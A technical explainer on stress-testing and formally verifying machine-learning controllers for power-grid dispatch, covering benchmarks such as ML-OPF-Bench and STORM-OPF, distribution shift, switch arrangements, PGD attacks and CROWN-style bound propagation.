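| Heat pumps and vehicles together | Each adds 0.25 pu to homes drawing 0.5 pu | 0.960 with one, 0.946 with both |
| High solar, low load | Plant stays at 1.378 pu while homes drop from 0.3 to 0.1 pu | 1.059 |
| Fault that disconnects inverters | Solar falls from 1.0 pu to zero; homes draw 0.7 pu and the battery charges at 0.5 pu | 0.934 |
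| Switched line | New route has twice the impedance; plant stays at 1.078 pu | 1.094 |
| Wrong line data | True impedance is 20% above the record; plant at 1.078 pu | 1.059 |
| Missing meter | Last reading of 0.3 pu persists after homes stop drawing power; plant at 1.378 pu | 1.063 |

Heat pumps and vehicles exceed the limit only together, so testing one change at a time would miss the violation. The fault case describes the feeder after its protection has acted, because a power flow calculates a steady state and cannot represent the fault itself.

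To test the effects of wrong line data or missing meters, the simulator must use the true values while the controller uses the recorded ones. If both use the utility's records, the plant whose true voltage is 1.078 pu appears to be exactly at the 1.05 pu limit, and the test misses the violation. The same applies to a switch whose position the control room has recorded wrongly.

Stress cases reveal a controller's weaknesses but give little indication of how often those weaknesses matter in operation. A controller that fails in 30% of stress cases may fail twice a year or twice a day, depending on how common such conditions are. Stress cases also cover only the dangers the tester thought of.

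### The cases that datasets leave out

Developers who train on solved examples usually drop the cases with no solution. If they build the test set the same way, it will also lack the hardest conditions.

Suppose the far-end load on the one-line feeder is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.2 pu on evenings with no sun and no battery. The line can deliver only about 0.927 pu within the voltage limit, so a filter that keeps only solvable cases removes the 39% with the heaviest loads. The mean load in the test set falls from 0.85 to 0.71 pu. Sampling heavier loads does not help, because the filter removes those too.

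Better coverage of the solvable region does not close this gap. *OPFLearnData*, a dataset from the US national laboratory NLR, covers more of the loads that have a feasible dispatch than typical datasets do. But it pairs load profiles with their optimal solutions, so it excludes loads that have no solution.

### Why the extremes are not enough

Testing only the highest load with no sun and the lowest load with full sun can miss voltage violations on unbalanced feeders. In linear models of balanced feeders, voltage always falls as load rises, so the highest load gives the lowest voltage and one power flow covers every smaller load. On unbalanced feeders, coupling between the phases can make voltage rise with load.

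*Robust Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Unbalanced Three-Phase Distribution Systems* measured the effect in July 2026. An operating envelope is the range of power the operator allows each customer to import or export. The usual method calculates the largest import the network can carry and assumes that any smaller import is safe.

On their two-node, 4.16 kV feeder, this method allowed customers on phases b and c to import 755 kW in total beyond the existing load. When they used all of it, the voltage on phase c was exactly 0.950 pu, the lower limit. When customers on phase b used only half their allowance, phase c fell to 0.937 pu, and when they used none, it fell to 0.924 pu. The undervoltage got worse as the feeder carried less power, because load on phase b had been holding up the voltage on phase c.

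Testing only at full import would have missed the violations on the second network, a 20-node, 400 V feeder with 15 homes, based on a Belgian residential network. Its voltage limits were 0.90 and 1.10 pu. With every home at its full import allowance, the lowest voltage was 0.900 pu and there were no violations. With the homes on phase c idle, there were 12 violations and the lowest voltage was 0.858 pu. Random use of the allowances also gave 12 violations, with a lowest voltage of 0.880 pu.

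The researchers then ran the optimisation for seven cases, covering every combination of phases at full import or idle except the one with all phases idle, and kept the most cautious result. This removed the violations in every scenario they tried, but cut the import allowance on the Belgian feeder from 54.0 to 31.1 kW. They warn that other combinations might be worse in extreme cases because the power flow equations are nonlinear.

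A learned controller is another reason to test the middle of the range, even on a balanced feeder. A network that misplaces the point where the one-line feeder's best solar output levels off may still be accurate in dim light and in full sun, so tests at only those extremes would miss the error.

### ML-OPF-Bench under familiar conditions

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of learned dispatch methods under changed conditions. It covers transmission systems with 30, 118 and 300 buses but no distribution feeders. The networks come from a public collection described in *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019). A task force of power engineers built the collection because small differences in network data and problem formulation made studies hard to compare.

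For each system, Liu and colleagues tried 50,000 random load patterns with a standard deviation of 12% and kept only those that IPOPT solved. They used 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Three of the twelve methods are trained only to reproduce the solver's solutions: linear regression, a plain neural network and a graph neural network, whose structure follows the grid's connections. Six add costs, penalties or the conditions for an optimum to the training. The other three correct the prediction or use it to set up a smaller optimisation. A second set of experiments used DC-OPF, a linear approximation of the problem.

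The next table gives the prediction error for four of the methods, measured as the average error in the generators' active power as a percentage of their average output. The error excludes the generator that balances supply and demand. The solver recovery method starts from the penalty-trained network and runs a conventional OPF solver whenever a power flow shows a violation.

| Method | 30-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus | Time per case, 300-bus |
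|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.040% | 0.518% | 4.565% | 27 ms |
| Plain network | 0.240% | 0.306% | 3.995% | 18 ms |
| Penalty-trained network | 1.970% | 1.088% | 10.718% | 18 ms |
| Penalty-trained network with solver recovery | 0.000% | 0.000% | 1.175% | 1,553 ms |

Liu and colleagues ranked the methods on accuracy, violations, cost and speed together. The plain network, linear regression and solver recovery tied for first on all three systems. Linear regression's high rank shows how narrow the test conditions are. The training data for the 118-bus system contained only five combinations of binding active-power limits on the generators, compared with 2,372 for the 300-bus system, where errors were many times larger.

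More training data reduced prediction error more than it reduced limit violations. Increasing the training set for the 118-bus system from 1,000 to 35,000 cases cut the plain network's prediction error by a factor of six, from 1.286% to 0.216%. Its average worst violation of a reactive power limit fell by less than half, from 0.098 to 0.056 pu. Larger networks were not always more accurate. One with four layers of 512 neurons had a higher error than one with four layers of 128, although training it took nearly five times as much computation.

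Solver recovery removed nearly all violations on the two smaller systems, but every test case triggered the solver. On the 118-bus system, recovery took 564 ms, longer than the 433 ms that Liu and colleagues give for a conventional solver. On the 300-bus system, it took 1,553 ms, about nine times faster than the conventional solver's roughly 14,000 ms. But recovery failed in 108 of the 1,000 test cases on the 300-bus system, and the method then returned the network's original dispatch. IPOPT had solved all of these cases when Liu and colleagues built the dataset, so the recovery solver failed to find a feasible dispatch that existed.

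### ML-OPF-Bench under heavy load

Liu and colleagues then tested the 118-bus models, without retraining, under two kinds of shift. The first raised the standard deviation of the loads from 12% to 25% and kept the original limits. The second used a heavily loaded, congested version of the system from the same public collection. The overload column shows how far the worst line in each case exceeds its rating, averaged over all cases.

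| Method | Familiar: error / overload | Wider variation: error / overload | Heavy load: error / overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.306% / 0.5% | 1.549% / 3.2% | 87.063% / 124% |
| Linear regression | 0.518% / 0.2% | 1.917% / 2.9% | 100.550% / 338% |
| Penalty-trained network | 1.088% / 0.5% | 1.919% / 3.2% | 69.080% / 257% |
| Network trained on optimality conditions | 0.669% / 1.1% | 2.267% / 3.4% | 90.142% / 167% |
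| Penalty-trained network with solver recovery | 0.000% / 0% | 0.000% / 0% | 0.000% / 0% |

Wider random variation made the errors a few times larger, but under heavy load the learned dispatches were unusable. The plain network's worst line carried more than twice its rating on average, and the balancing generator, which covers whatever the others do not, was outside its range by about 17 pu, or 1,700 MW on a 100 MVA base. The graph neural network's setpoints gave no power flow solution in any test case. Methods trained with penalties or physical equations also failed, with total violations about as large as the plain network's.

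These figures reflect changed limits as well as changed loads. The heavily loaded system has its own operating limits, which the networks could not take into account because their main input was the loads. The solver in the recovery method used the new limits, so its perfect score reflects having the right information as well as the ability of optimisation to cope with heavy load. Liu and colleagues make the same point. Only the wider-variation test isolates the effect of the loads. They did not test heavy load with the old limits, so it is unclear how much of the 87% error comes from each change.

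A change in limits can cause large violations even when load and sunshine stay the same. Suppose a utility lowers the voltage limit on the one-line feeder from 1.05 to 1.03 pu. The largest permitted solar output falls from 1.078 to 0.628 pu, so a controller trained with the old limit sets an output 72% too high on every sunny day. A controller that takes the limits as inputs could adapt, provided its training included different limits.

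In the DC version of the heavy-load test, one method moved the network's prediction to the nearest dispatch within the new limits. The corrected dispatch had no violations and cost 3.8% more than the optimum, even though the original prediction had an error of 66%. Correcting a dispatch to meet the limits in force appears to protect against shifts that training did not cover, though running the solver takes time.

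### STORM-OPF and training on stressed cases

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) report in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* that the main result of their STORM-OPF benchmark, published earlier that year, was that learned methods that did well under normal conditions could lose much of their feasibility under stressed ones. Adding stressed cases to the training data did not consistently restore it.

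Their newer study tests three learned methods on the same kinds of stress, using the IEEE 14-bus system, a small model of part of the American transmission grid in 1962. They trained each method on loads within 10% of the base case and then tested it on 1,000 cases of each kind of stress. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and calculates the rest from the power flow equations. The physics-informed network (PINN) includes those equations in its training, and FSNet searches for a feasible point on every dispatch it produces. The table gives the share of feasible dispatches.

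| Test conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Extreme weather | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Light load | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A conventional solver found a feasible dispatch in every case, so the learned methods were responsible for all the failures. DeepOPF handled heavy load fairly well but could not handle light load at all, a failure that testing only high demand would miss. Testing light load matters even more on a feeder with many solar panels, because voltage rises there when load is light.

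FSNet continued to perform well under every shift, and a correction step that checks each dispatch with a power flow brought all three methods to 100%. As with solver recovery in *ML-OPF-Bench*, correcting dispatches at the time of use worked where training had not. However, the network has only 14 buses, and Afrin and Ardakanian have not yet tested larger grids or changed connections.

### Feeders with changing switch positions

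On transmission grids, researchers usually test changed connections by removing a line or generator. *PF∆*, a collection of 859,800 solved power flows on six sizes of grid, includes cases with one or two components out of service, and *SafePowerGraph* (2026), a benchmark for graph neural networks, also covers single outages. On a radial feeder, however, losing a line cuts off all customers beyond it until the operator closes another switch, so the condition to test is the rearranged feeder.

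The main evidence on rearranged feeders comes from the August 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, whose controller takes the switch positions as an input. They tested it on five feeders: one with 13 buses and 2 switches, one with 123 buses and 8 switches, one with 240 buses and 9 switches, one with 906 buses and 8 switches, and one with 8,500 nodes and 45 switches. In every training and test case, they set each switch open or closed with equal probability. Loads ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 times the base load, and available solar power ranged from zero to the plants' full rating.

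On cases with a feasible dispatch, the largest violation per case averaged at most 0.0003 on the 8,500-node feeder and 0.00000003 on the 906-bus feeder. The controller's repair step cut these averages by a factor of ten to a thousand. Removing the switch positions from the network's input made the cost gaps substantially larger, so the network was using them.

How well this tests the controller on new switch arrangements depends on the feeder. Two switches have 4 possible arrangements, eight have 256 and nine have 512. With 200,000 training cases, the network trained on each of the 123-bus feeder's 256 arrangements about 780 times, so none of the arrangements in the test were new to it. The 8,500-node feeder has about 35 trillion arrangements, and nearly every test case used one that was absent from training. The good result on that feeder is therefore the strongest evidence that a controller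 can generalise to unfamiliar arrangements.

Test cases with randomly set switches can also miss the arrangements operators use most. Operators keep a feeder close to one normal arrangement and change a switch or two for maintenance or after a fault. With 45 switches, only 1,036 arrangements lie within two changes of the normal one, so 2,000 random test cases would almost certainly include none of them. The 8,500-node test missed the arrangement in use most days, though it covered others that an operator might never use.

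Nguyen and colleagues also tested two regimes that they call extreme. The high-load regime had loads of 0.6 to 1.0 times the base and little sun, and the low-load regime had loads of 0.2 to 0.5 times the base and plenty of sun. Both lie inside the training range, which reaches 1.5 times the base load. The controller did well in both, and its largest average cost gap was 0.25%, in the high-load regime, but these tests don't show how it would perform outside the training range.

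Two other experiments did go outside the training range. In one, Nguyen and colleagues trained the controller on loads of 0.2 to 0.8 times the base and tested it on loads up to 1.5 times the base. Violations averaged about 0.001 and cost gaps stayed below 0.3%. In the other, they added increasing random noise to the loads and solar availability. Violations from the network alone grew steadily with the noise, while violations after repair stayed nearly constant and cost gaps stayed below 1%.

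They also varied the share of high-load and low-load cases in the training data. This had little effect on violations after repair, and giving one regime more weight did not reliably lower costs in that regime. On the 240-bus feeder, the training mix with the most high-load cases raised the cost gap in the low-load regime to about 1.4%. STORM-OPF also found that adding stressed training cases is not a reliable remedy. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training over the widest possible range instead.

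The controller had the correct switch positions and line data in all these robustness tests. The repair step uses the same data, so a wrongly recorded switch could cause errors in both the network's output and its repair. The study also kept the limits fixed, whereas the heavy-load test in *ML-OPF-Bench* changed them.

### Building a test set for one feeder

The procedure below combines these methods for a utility that has a three-phase model of its feeder and at least a year of meter data.

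1. **Record the training range.** List the lowest and highest value of each load, each plant's available power, the limits and the switch arrangements used in training. Label every test case as inside or outside this range. A case can be outside even if each value is inside, for example if training never combined full sun with low load.

2. **Keep two copies of the feeder.** The simulator uses the first as the true feeder. The controller and any repair step use the second, which holds the utility's records. The copies start out identical.

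3. **Sample recorded days.** Take one interval from each of as many days as possible to estimate the failure rate, and run some complete days to test batteries and the duration of violations. Use load, solar and temperature data from the same place and time.

4. **Add expected changes.** Repeat the recorded days with the heat pumps, vehicles and solar panels that the utility expects during the controller's life. Connect them to the phases that real customers are likely to use.

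5. **Generate correlated random cases.** Vary loads and solar output with shared and individual factors. Widen the variation until a solver finds some cases with no feasible dispatch, and keep those cases as a separate group.

6. **Test combinations of phases.** For high load and for high solar output, run all seven combinations of phases at full power, with the other phases idle. Add random combinations and intermediate levels, because the worst voltage may lie between the extremes.

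7. **Change the switches as operators do.** Test the normal arrangement, every single change and every pair of changes, leaving out those that cut off customers. For 45 switches this is at most 1,036 arrangements, and ten load and solar conditions for each give about 10,000 power flows. Add random arrangements if operators might use them.

8. **Change limits and loads separately.** Run the normal loads with new limits, heavy loads with the old limits, and then heavy loads with new limits. Three results make it possible to see which change caused a failure.

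9. **Corrupt the controller's data.** Change line impedances in the simulator by 20%, move some homes to another phase, freeze meter readings and give the controller a wrong switch position. Leave the second copy of the feeder as it was.

10. **Search near the failures.** Generate new cases close to each failed one to find out how large the failing region is. If developers use any of these cases for retraining, replace them with new ones before the next test.

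Each group needs at least 300 independent cases so that, if none fails, the upper limit on its failure rate (3/n) is 1%. Each group also needs separate results. If a controller passes all 1,000 recorded cases and fails 60 of 200 stress cases, the combined failure rate is 5%, but adding another 1,000 recorded cases that it passes would lower the rate to 2.7% without any change in the controller.

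## Bounding the worst violation over all inputs

Sampled test cases show how often a controller fails, but the worst input may lie between the samples. Attacks and verification both consider a whole range of inputs, such as every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum. An attack searches for the input that causes the largest violation. Any violation it finds is real, so the true worst violation is at least that large. Verification proves that no input in the range causes a violation above some ceiling. If an attack finds an overvoltage of 0.004 pu and verification proves a ceiling of 0.010 pu, the worst overvoltage lies between the two.

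### Searching for a bad input

Let a be the solar power available on the one-line feeder, between 0.8 and 1.2 pu, and suppose training has produced a controller with a slightly wavy output:

p = a − 1.5 max(0, a − 1.03) + max(0, a − 1.10).

The controller's output tracks the available solar power up to 1.03 pu, falls to 0.995 pu at a = 1.10, and rises to 1.045 pu in full sun. Under the full DistFlow equations, the voltage limit allows an output of up to 1.078 pu, so this controller is always feasible. A tester who does not know this would search for the input that produces the largest output.

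The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from some point in the range and calculates how the violation changes with each input. It then moves every input a small step in the direction that makes the violation larger, moves any input that has left its range back to the nearest edge, and repeats. From a = 0.9, the attack moves up to a = 1.03 and stops, because the output falls on both sides. It reaches the true maximum of 1.045 pu only if it starts above a = 1.10, in the top quarter of the range, so ten random starts all miss it about 6% of the time.

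An attack can stop at a local maximum, so testers run it from a large batch of starting points at once, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. A real feeder has hundreds of inputs and many local maxima, so an attack that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists.

A successful attack gives the tester a specific input. The tester should run it through the reference power flow to reproduce the violation, and check that every load lies strictly inside the stated range. The annual competition for neural network verifiers has adopted a similar rule. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tolerance on the input range would change the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an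 input just outside the range. The competition allows an error of 0.0001 on the output to avoid penalising tools for rounding, but an input that needs this allowance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

Developers also use attacks in training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning voltage controller against PGD to protect it from cyberattacks. The final test of such a controller should use a different or stronger attack, because the controller was trained to withstand this one.

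### Encoding a network exactly

Most dispatch networks use ReLU neurons. Each one calculates z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, z). Suppose z always lies between zmin, which is negative, and zmax, which is positive. With a yes-or-no variable b, the neuron is exactly equivalent to

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ zmax × b

y ≤ z − zmin × (1 − b)

b = 0 or 1.

When b = 0, the first and third lines force y to zero, and the second then requires z to be zero or negative. When b = 1, the second and fourth lines force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be zero or positive. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the worst violation is a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver maximises the violation over all inputs and all settings of the yes-or-no variables. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact worst case and the input that causes it. Panagi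 and colleagues' dispatch solver used the same kind of encoding for its learned voltage model.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues were the first to apply this to networks that predict dispatch. They used DC-OPF, which holds voltages constant and makes line flows linear, so the limits added no nonlinear terms. For each of seven transmission systems, they trained five networks with three layers of 50 neurons and let every load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They compared the proven worst violation with the largest one among their 100,000 training and test samples.

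| System | Generator limits: largest in samples (MW) | Generator limits: proven worst (MW) | Line limits: largest in samples (MW) | Line limits: proven worst (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57-bus | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300-bus | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across the seven systems, the proven worst case was on average 6.7 times the largest sampled violation. For line limits on the 118-bus system, it was 32.7 times as large. On the 57-bus system, the solver proved that no load pattern in the range overloads a line.

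The worst inputs lay on the boundary of the load range, and random samples seldom put many loads near the ends of their ranges at once. The 118-bus system has 99 loads. If each varies uniformly and independently, the chance that every load falls within 5% of either end of its range is 10⁻⁹⁹. On the three systems that Venzke and colleagues examined, narrowing every load's range by 8 percentage points at each end cut the worst violations to less than a fifth of their size. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range than the one it will operate in.

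Venzke and colleagues kept the programs small by fixing every neuron that was always on or always off in their samples, about 57% of the total. This weakens the guarantee because the search excludes any input that would flip one of those neurons. A verifier can avoid this problem by fixing a neuron only when zmin and zmax prove which state it is in.

The full AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes the worst violation much harder to bound. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt in which a solver could not determine the worst line-flow violation on a 39-bus system within five hours. The paper itself bounds the error of neural power flow models against the true equations on systems of 14 to 200 buses. A dispatch solver that relies on a learned grid model needs this kind of bound.

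Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis replaced the exact problem with a smoother approximation that can only overestimate the error, then tightened it in rounds. For active power on the 200-bus system, their upper bounds were on average about 950 times lower than those of Gurobi, a commercial solver, after the same computing time. Gurobi did better on some other quantities, including a voltage on the 57-bus system. Each bound on the 200-bus system took about 40 minutes, so bounding all 1,090 network outputs one after another, in one direction only, would take about a month.

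### Passing bounds through the network

A faster method gives up exactness and passes guaranteed bounds through the network. A simpler controller for the one-line feeder shows how:

p = a − max(0, a − 1.03), with a between 0.8 and 1.2.

The controller injects all the available power, a, up to 1.03 pu and then levels off. The crudest bound on its output p treats the two terms of p separately. The first term, a, lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second, which is subtracted from it, lies between 0 and 0.17, so p lies between 0.63 and 1.2. Neither extreme can occur, because the second term is 0.17 when a is 1.2 and smaller otherwise.

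CROWN, the best-known family of methods, keeps track of how each term depends on the input. It encloses every neuron that may be on or off between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ zmax × (z − zmin) / (zmax − zmin),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Here z = a − 1.03 runs from −0.23 to 0.17. The controller subtracts the neuron's output, so a ceiling on p needs the lower line:

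p ≤ a − α(a − 1.03) ≤ 1.2 − 0.17α.

The last step sets a to 1.2, where the expression is largest. The simplified formula V² = 1 + 0.1p then gives a valid upper bound on the voltage, because line losses can only lower the voltage at the plant.

| Slope α | Ceiling on output (pu) | Ceiling on voltage (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.058 |
| 0.5 | 1.115 | 1.054 |
| 1 | 1.030 | 1.0502 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound on the same controller's output, but only α = 1 gives the true maximum. The original CROWN sets the slopes by a simple rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the bound. The controller is feasible at 1.03 pu, where its true voltage is 1.048 pu, but even the lowest voltage bound in the table exceeds the 1.05 pu limit by 0.0002 pu because the voltage formula ignores losses.

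In a network with several layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until the output has a linear upper bound in terms of the inputs alone. The maximum of this bound over a box is easy to compute because it occurs with each input at one end of its range. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that one such pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient.

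With as few as two neurons, a gap can remain whatever slope is chosen. For the wavy controller of the previous example, the best slope on the first neuron is 5/6, which gives an upper bound of 1.0875 pu, while the true maximum is 1.045 pu. The first neuron's line is exact only at a = 1.03 and the second's only at the ends of the range, so their combination is not exact anywhere. The voltage limit allows 1.078 pu, so a verifier that stopped here could not confirm that the controller is safe, even with the exact voltage equations.

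Branch and bound closes the gap here with a single split of the range at a = 1.0. Below the split, both neurons are off and p equals a, so p is at most 1.0. Above it, the second neuron's upper line becomes 0.5(a − 1.0), and with α = 1 the combined upper bound is a constant 1.045 pu, which is the true maximum.

Large networks need many more pieces. Halving the range of every load on a feeder with 85 homes gives 2⁸⁵ pieces, so verifiers split only the inputs that affect the bound most, or split on whether individual neurons are on or off. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a GPU. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe the usual order of work as an attack, then a single pass of bounds, then branch and bound if the question is still open. In principle, enough splitting resolves any question about a ReLU network, but the verifier has a time limit and returns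 "unknown" if it runs out of time.

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition, where the best tools all combined bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. One benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, consists of networks that predict AC dispatch. Because the competition's question format could not express the AC equations when its developers built it, they added them to the network as extra layers, which calculate how far each prediction breaks the limits on voltage, line flow, generator output and power balance. The verifier must show that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The developers chose tolerances and load ranges for which a simple PGD attack finds no counterexample, so the benchmark starts where an attack-based test would have stopped.

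Verifiers also have bugs. On the competition's main benchmarks, eight of thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and an early prototype gave 955. If a utility's decision depends on a proof, it is worth running a second verifier.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a ceiling

A verifier answers a yes-or-no question about one threshold at a time, such as whether the violation can exceed 0.01 pu. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) points out that a specialised verifier can stop as soon as its bound settles the answer, which general solvers such as Gurobi cannot easily do. But a yes-or-no answer does not give an engineer the size of the worst violation.

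Giraud and colleagues bound the worst violation with a binary search, which keeps a lower and an upper end for the answer and tests the midpoint. If the verifier proves that no violation exceeds the midpoint, the upper end moves down to it. If the verifier finds a larger violation, the lower end moves up to the size of that violation. If time runs out, the lower end moves up to the midpoint.

The search for the wavy controller's largest output starts with the interval from 1.00 to 1.20 pu. The verifier proves an upper bound of 1.10 in a single pass and 1.05 after one split. It then disproves a bound of 1.025 by finding the input a = 1.2, which gives an output of 1.045. These three queries narrow the largest output to between 1.045 and 1.05 pu.

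Now suppose there is no time to split. The verifier still proves 1.10 but returns "unknown" for 1.05 and then 1.075, so the search ends with an interval from 1.075 to 1.10. The ceiling of 1.10 is valid, but 1.075 is not a valid lower bound, because no input produces it. Anyone who publishes a ceiling from this method should also give the largest violation an attack has found, so that readers can see the range in which the worst violation could lie.

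### Verified ceilings on systems of 57 to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues applied the method to AC dispatch on four transmission systems, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They compared a setpoint predictor with a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. They trained an ordinary version of each, with a penalty on violations in the training cases, and a bound-trained version, which added a penalty on the ceiling that a fast CROWN pass gives for the whole load range. Training can lower this ceiling because a CROWN pass is differentiable. After training, they calculated the final ceilings with the full α,β-CROWN verifier and the binary search.

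The table gives voltage violations for the voltage predictor, beyond the limit and in pu.

| System | Ordinary: largest in 5,000 tests | Ordinary: verified ceiling | Bound-trained: largest in 5,000 tests | Bound-trained: verified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118-bus | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

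On the 793-bus system, the ceiling on the ordinary network's worst violation was 53.0 pu, 5,300 times the largest violation found in testing. Bound training reduced the ceiling to 0.35 pu. It also reduced the ceiling on line-flow violations from 38.3 to 2.1 pu on the 793-bus system and from 11.0 pu to zero on the 57-bus system. A ceiling of zero proves that the predicted line flows stay within their limits for every load pattern in the range.

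An excess of 0.35 pu is still far too large for operation, as Giraud and colleagues acknowledge. On the 793-bus system, bound training also raised the largest voltage violation in testing from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training took 28 hours instead of 20, although the dispatches came slightly closer to the optimal cost. Because the penalty averages over all limits, a few violations can stay high. On the 118-bus system, the penalty brought more than 70% of the generator violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity but left one at 10.8%.

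The ceiling of 53.0 pu is inflated, so it does not mean that some load pattern would produce such a voltage. The verifier had 300 seconds on the two larger systems and 100 on the smaller ones, which Giraud and colleagues say cut the search short for some limits. The 793-bus network also has 750 neurons in three layers, and the slack in each layer's linear bounds carries into the next.

The grid equations also add slack, because power is voltage times current and the verifier has to enclose each product between flat surfaces. If a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 pu and a current between −1 and 1 pu, the standard enclosure allows a power of up to 0.1 pu at a voltage of 1.0 pu and a current of zero, where the true power is zero. Low-impedance lines then multiply the slack in the voltages, just as they multiply prediction errors.

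Part of the gap may also be real. Loads in the 5,000 test cases tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, but the verified range includes patterns in which half the loads are at their maximum and the other half at their minimum, and these patterns may cause larger violations than any test case did.

An experiment with narrower load ranges suggests that slack can make up much of a ceiling. For the setpoint predictors, nearly all the ceilings shrank to at most 5% of the original violation as the range narrowed towards a single point. For the voltage predictors, large ceilings remained even in tiny ranges. The true violation in a tiny range can hardly differ from the violation at its centre, so most of what remained was probably slack.

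Bound training may have reduced the true worst case, the slack in the bound, or both, so the fall from 53.0 to 0.35 pu does not measure how much safer the 793-bus controller became. The bound-trained network's true worst voltage violation lies between 0.05 and 0.35 pu. A strong attack over the full load range could raise the lower figure, but Giraud and colleagues do not report one.

### Voltages calculated by a power flow

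An upper bound on a voltage predictor's output covers only the predicted voltages, and the voltages its setpoints would produce on the feeder may differ. For the proof to hold on the real grid, the tester also needs an upper bound on the mismatch between the predicted voltages and the setpoints.

A setpoint predictor followed by a power flow has no such mismatch, but bound propagation cannot cover the power flow step. It passes bounds through a fixed chain of formulas, one at a time. A network is such a chain, but a power flow solver repeats its calculation until the answer stops changing. Giraud and colleagues could therefore verify only the setpoint predictors' direct outputs, which are generator power and generator voltage. On the 793-bus system, bound training cut the bounds on the worst violation from 38.9 to 4.1 pu for power and from 2.83 to 0.09 pu for voltage. A clipping step can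 enforce limits on these outputs anyway. Line flows and voltages elsewhere, whose limits are the ones a feeder operator worries about, remained unverified.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis suggest a way round this. The verifier would treat the unknown voltages as variables and the power flow equations as constraints, then look for the largest line flow over all loads and all voltages consistent with the network's setpoints, without running a solver. They did not test the idea. Their existing method already had numerical problems, and they don't expect to solve problems much larger than their 200-bus case without a different formulation. Giraud and colleagues also plan to work on guaranteed enclosures of the power flow solution.

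On a balanced radial feeder, violations of the upper voltage limit are easier to bound. In the DistFlow equations, losses add to the power that each line and every line upstream must carry, and this lowers the voltages by more than the last term of the voltage equation raises them. The linear model omits both effects, so it never underestimates a voltage. It is a matrix multiplication, so a tester can attach it to a setpoint predictor as a final layer and propagate bounds through the combined network. For the simple controller above, the linear model overestimated the voltage by about 0.002 pu at an output of 1.03 pu. For undervoltage and line current, the linear model errs in the unsafe direction, so the tester would also need a proven upper bound on the losses.

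### Small networks and trainable bounds

The number of on/off patterns that branch and bound may have to consider doubles with every neuron. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) argue that most dispatch networks are far wider than they need to be. They trained a very small network, then repeatedly added ten neurons to each of its two hidden layers and retrained it until the validation error stopped falling. On the 118-bus transmission system, they stopped at 50 neurons per layer, compared with 472 in the comparison networks. The small network had 31,900 parameters, compared with 498,000. Its average cost gap was 0.05% and its average power balance error was 0.049 pu, compared with 0.55% and 0.215 pu for the wide network trained the same way.

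Khandelwal and colleagues present this as a step towards verification but did not run a verifier on the result. A small network is also not necessarily safe. Their small network exceeded a limit by up to 0.18 pu in testing before clipping, while one of the wide networks, trained on absolute instead of squared errors, exceeded limits by at most 0.006 pu.

A network's verifiability depends only partly on its size. In Giraud and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary and bound-trained networks for the 793-bus system had the same number of neurons, but their voltage ceilings differed by a factor of 150. Removing connections also helps, because it narrows the range of values each neuron can take. Venzke and colleagues set 80% of their networks' weights to zero during training, and Giraud and colleagues removed half. A developer who wants a proof therefore has to plan for it during training.

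### Controllers that act repeatedly

Methods for verifying a single dispatch also apply to reinforcement-learning policies if the question is about one step. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. The tester picks a set of states, such as those with a low battery and a heavy load, and proves that the policy never chooses a forbidden action there. Ordinary verifiers can do this, but they cannot show that the policy avoids dangerous states, because that depends on how the feeder and the batteries respond over many steps.

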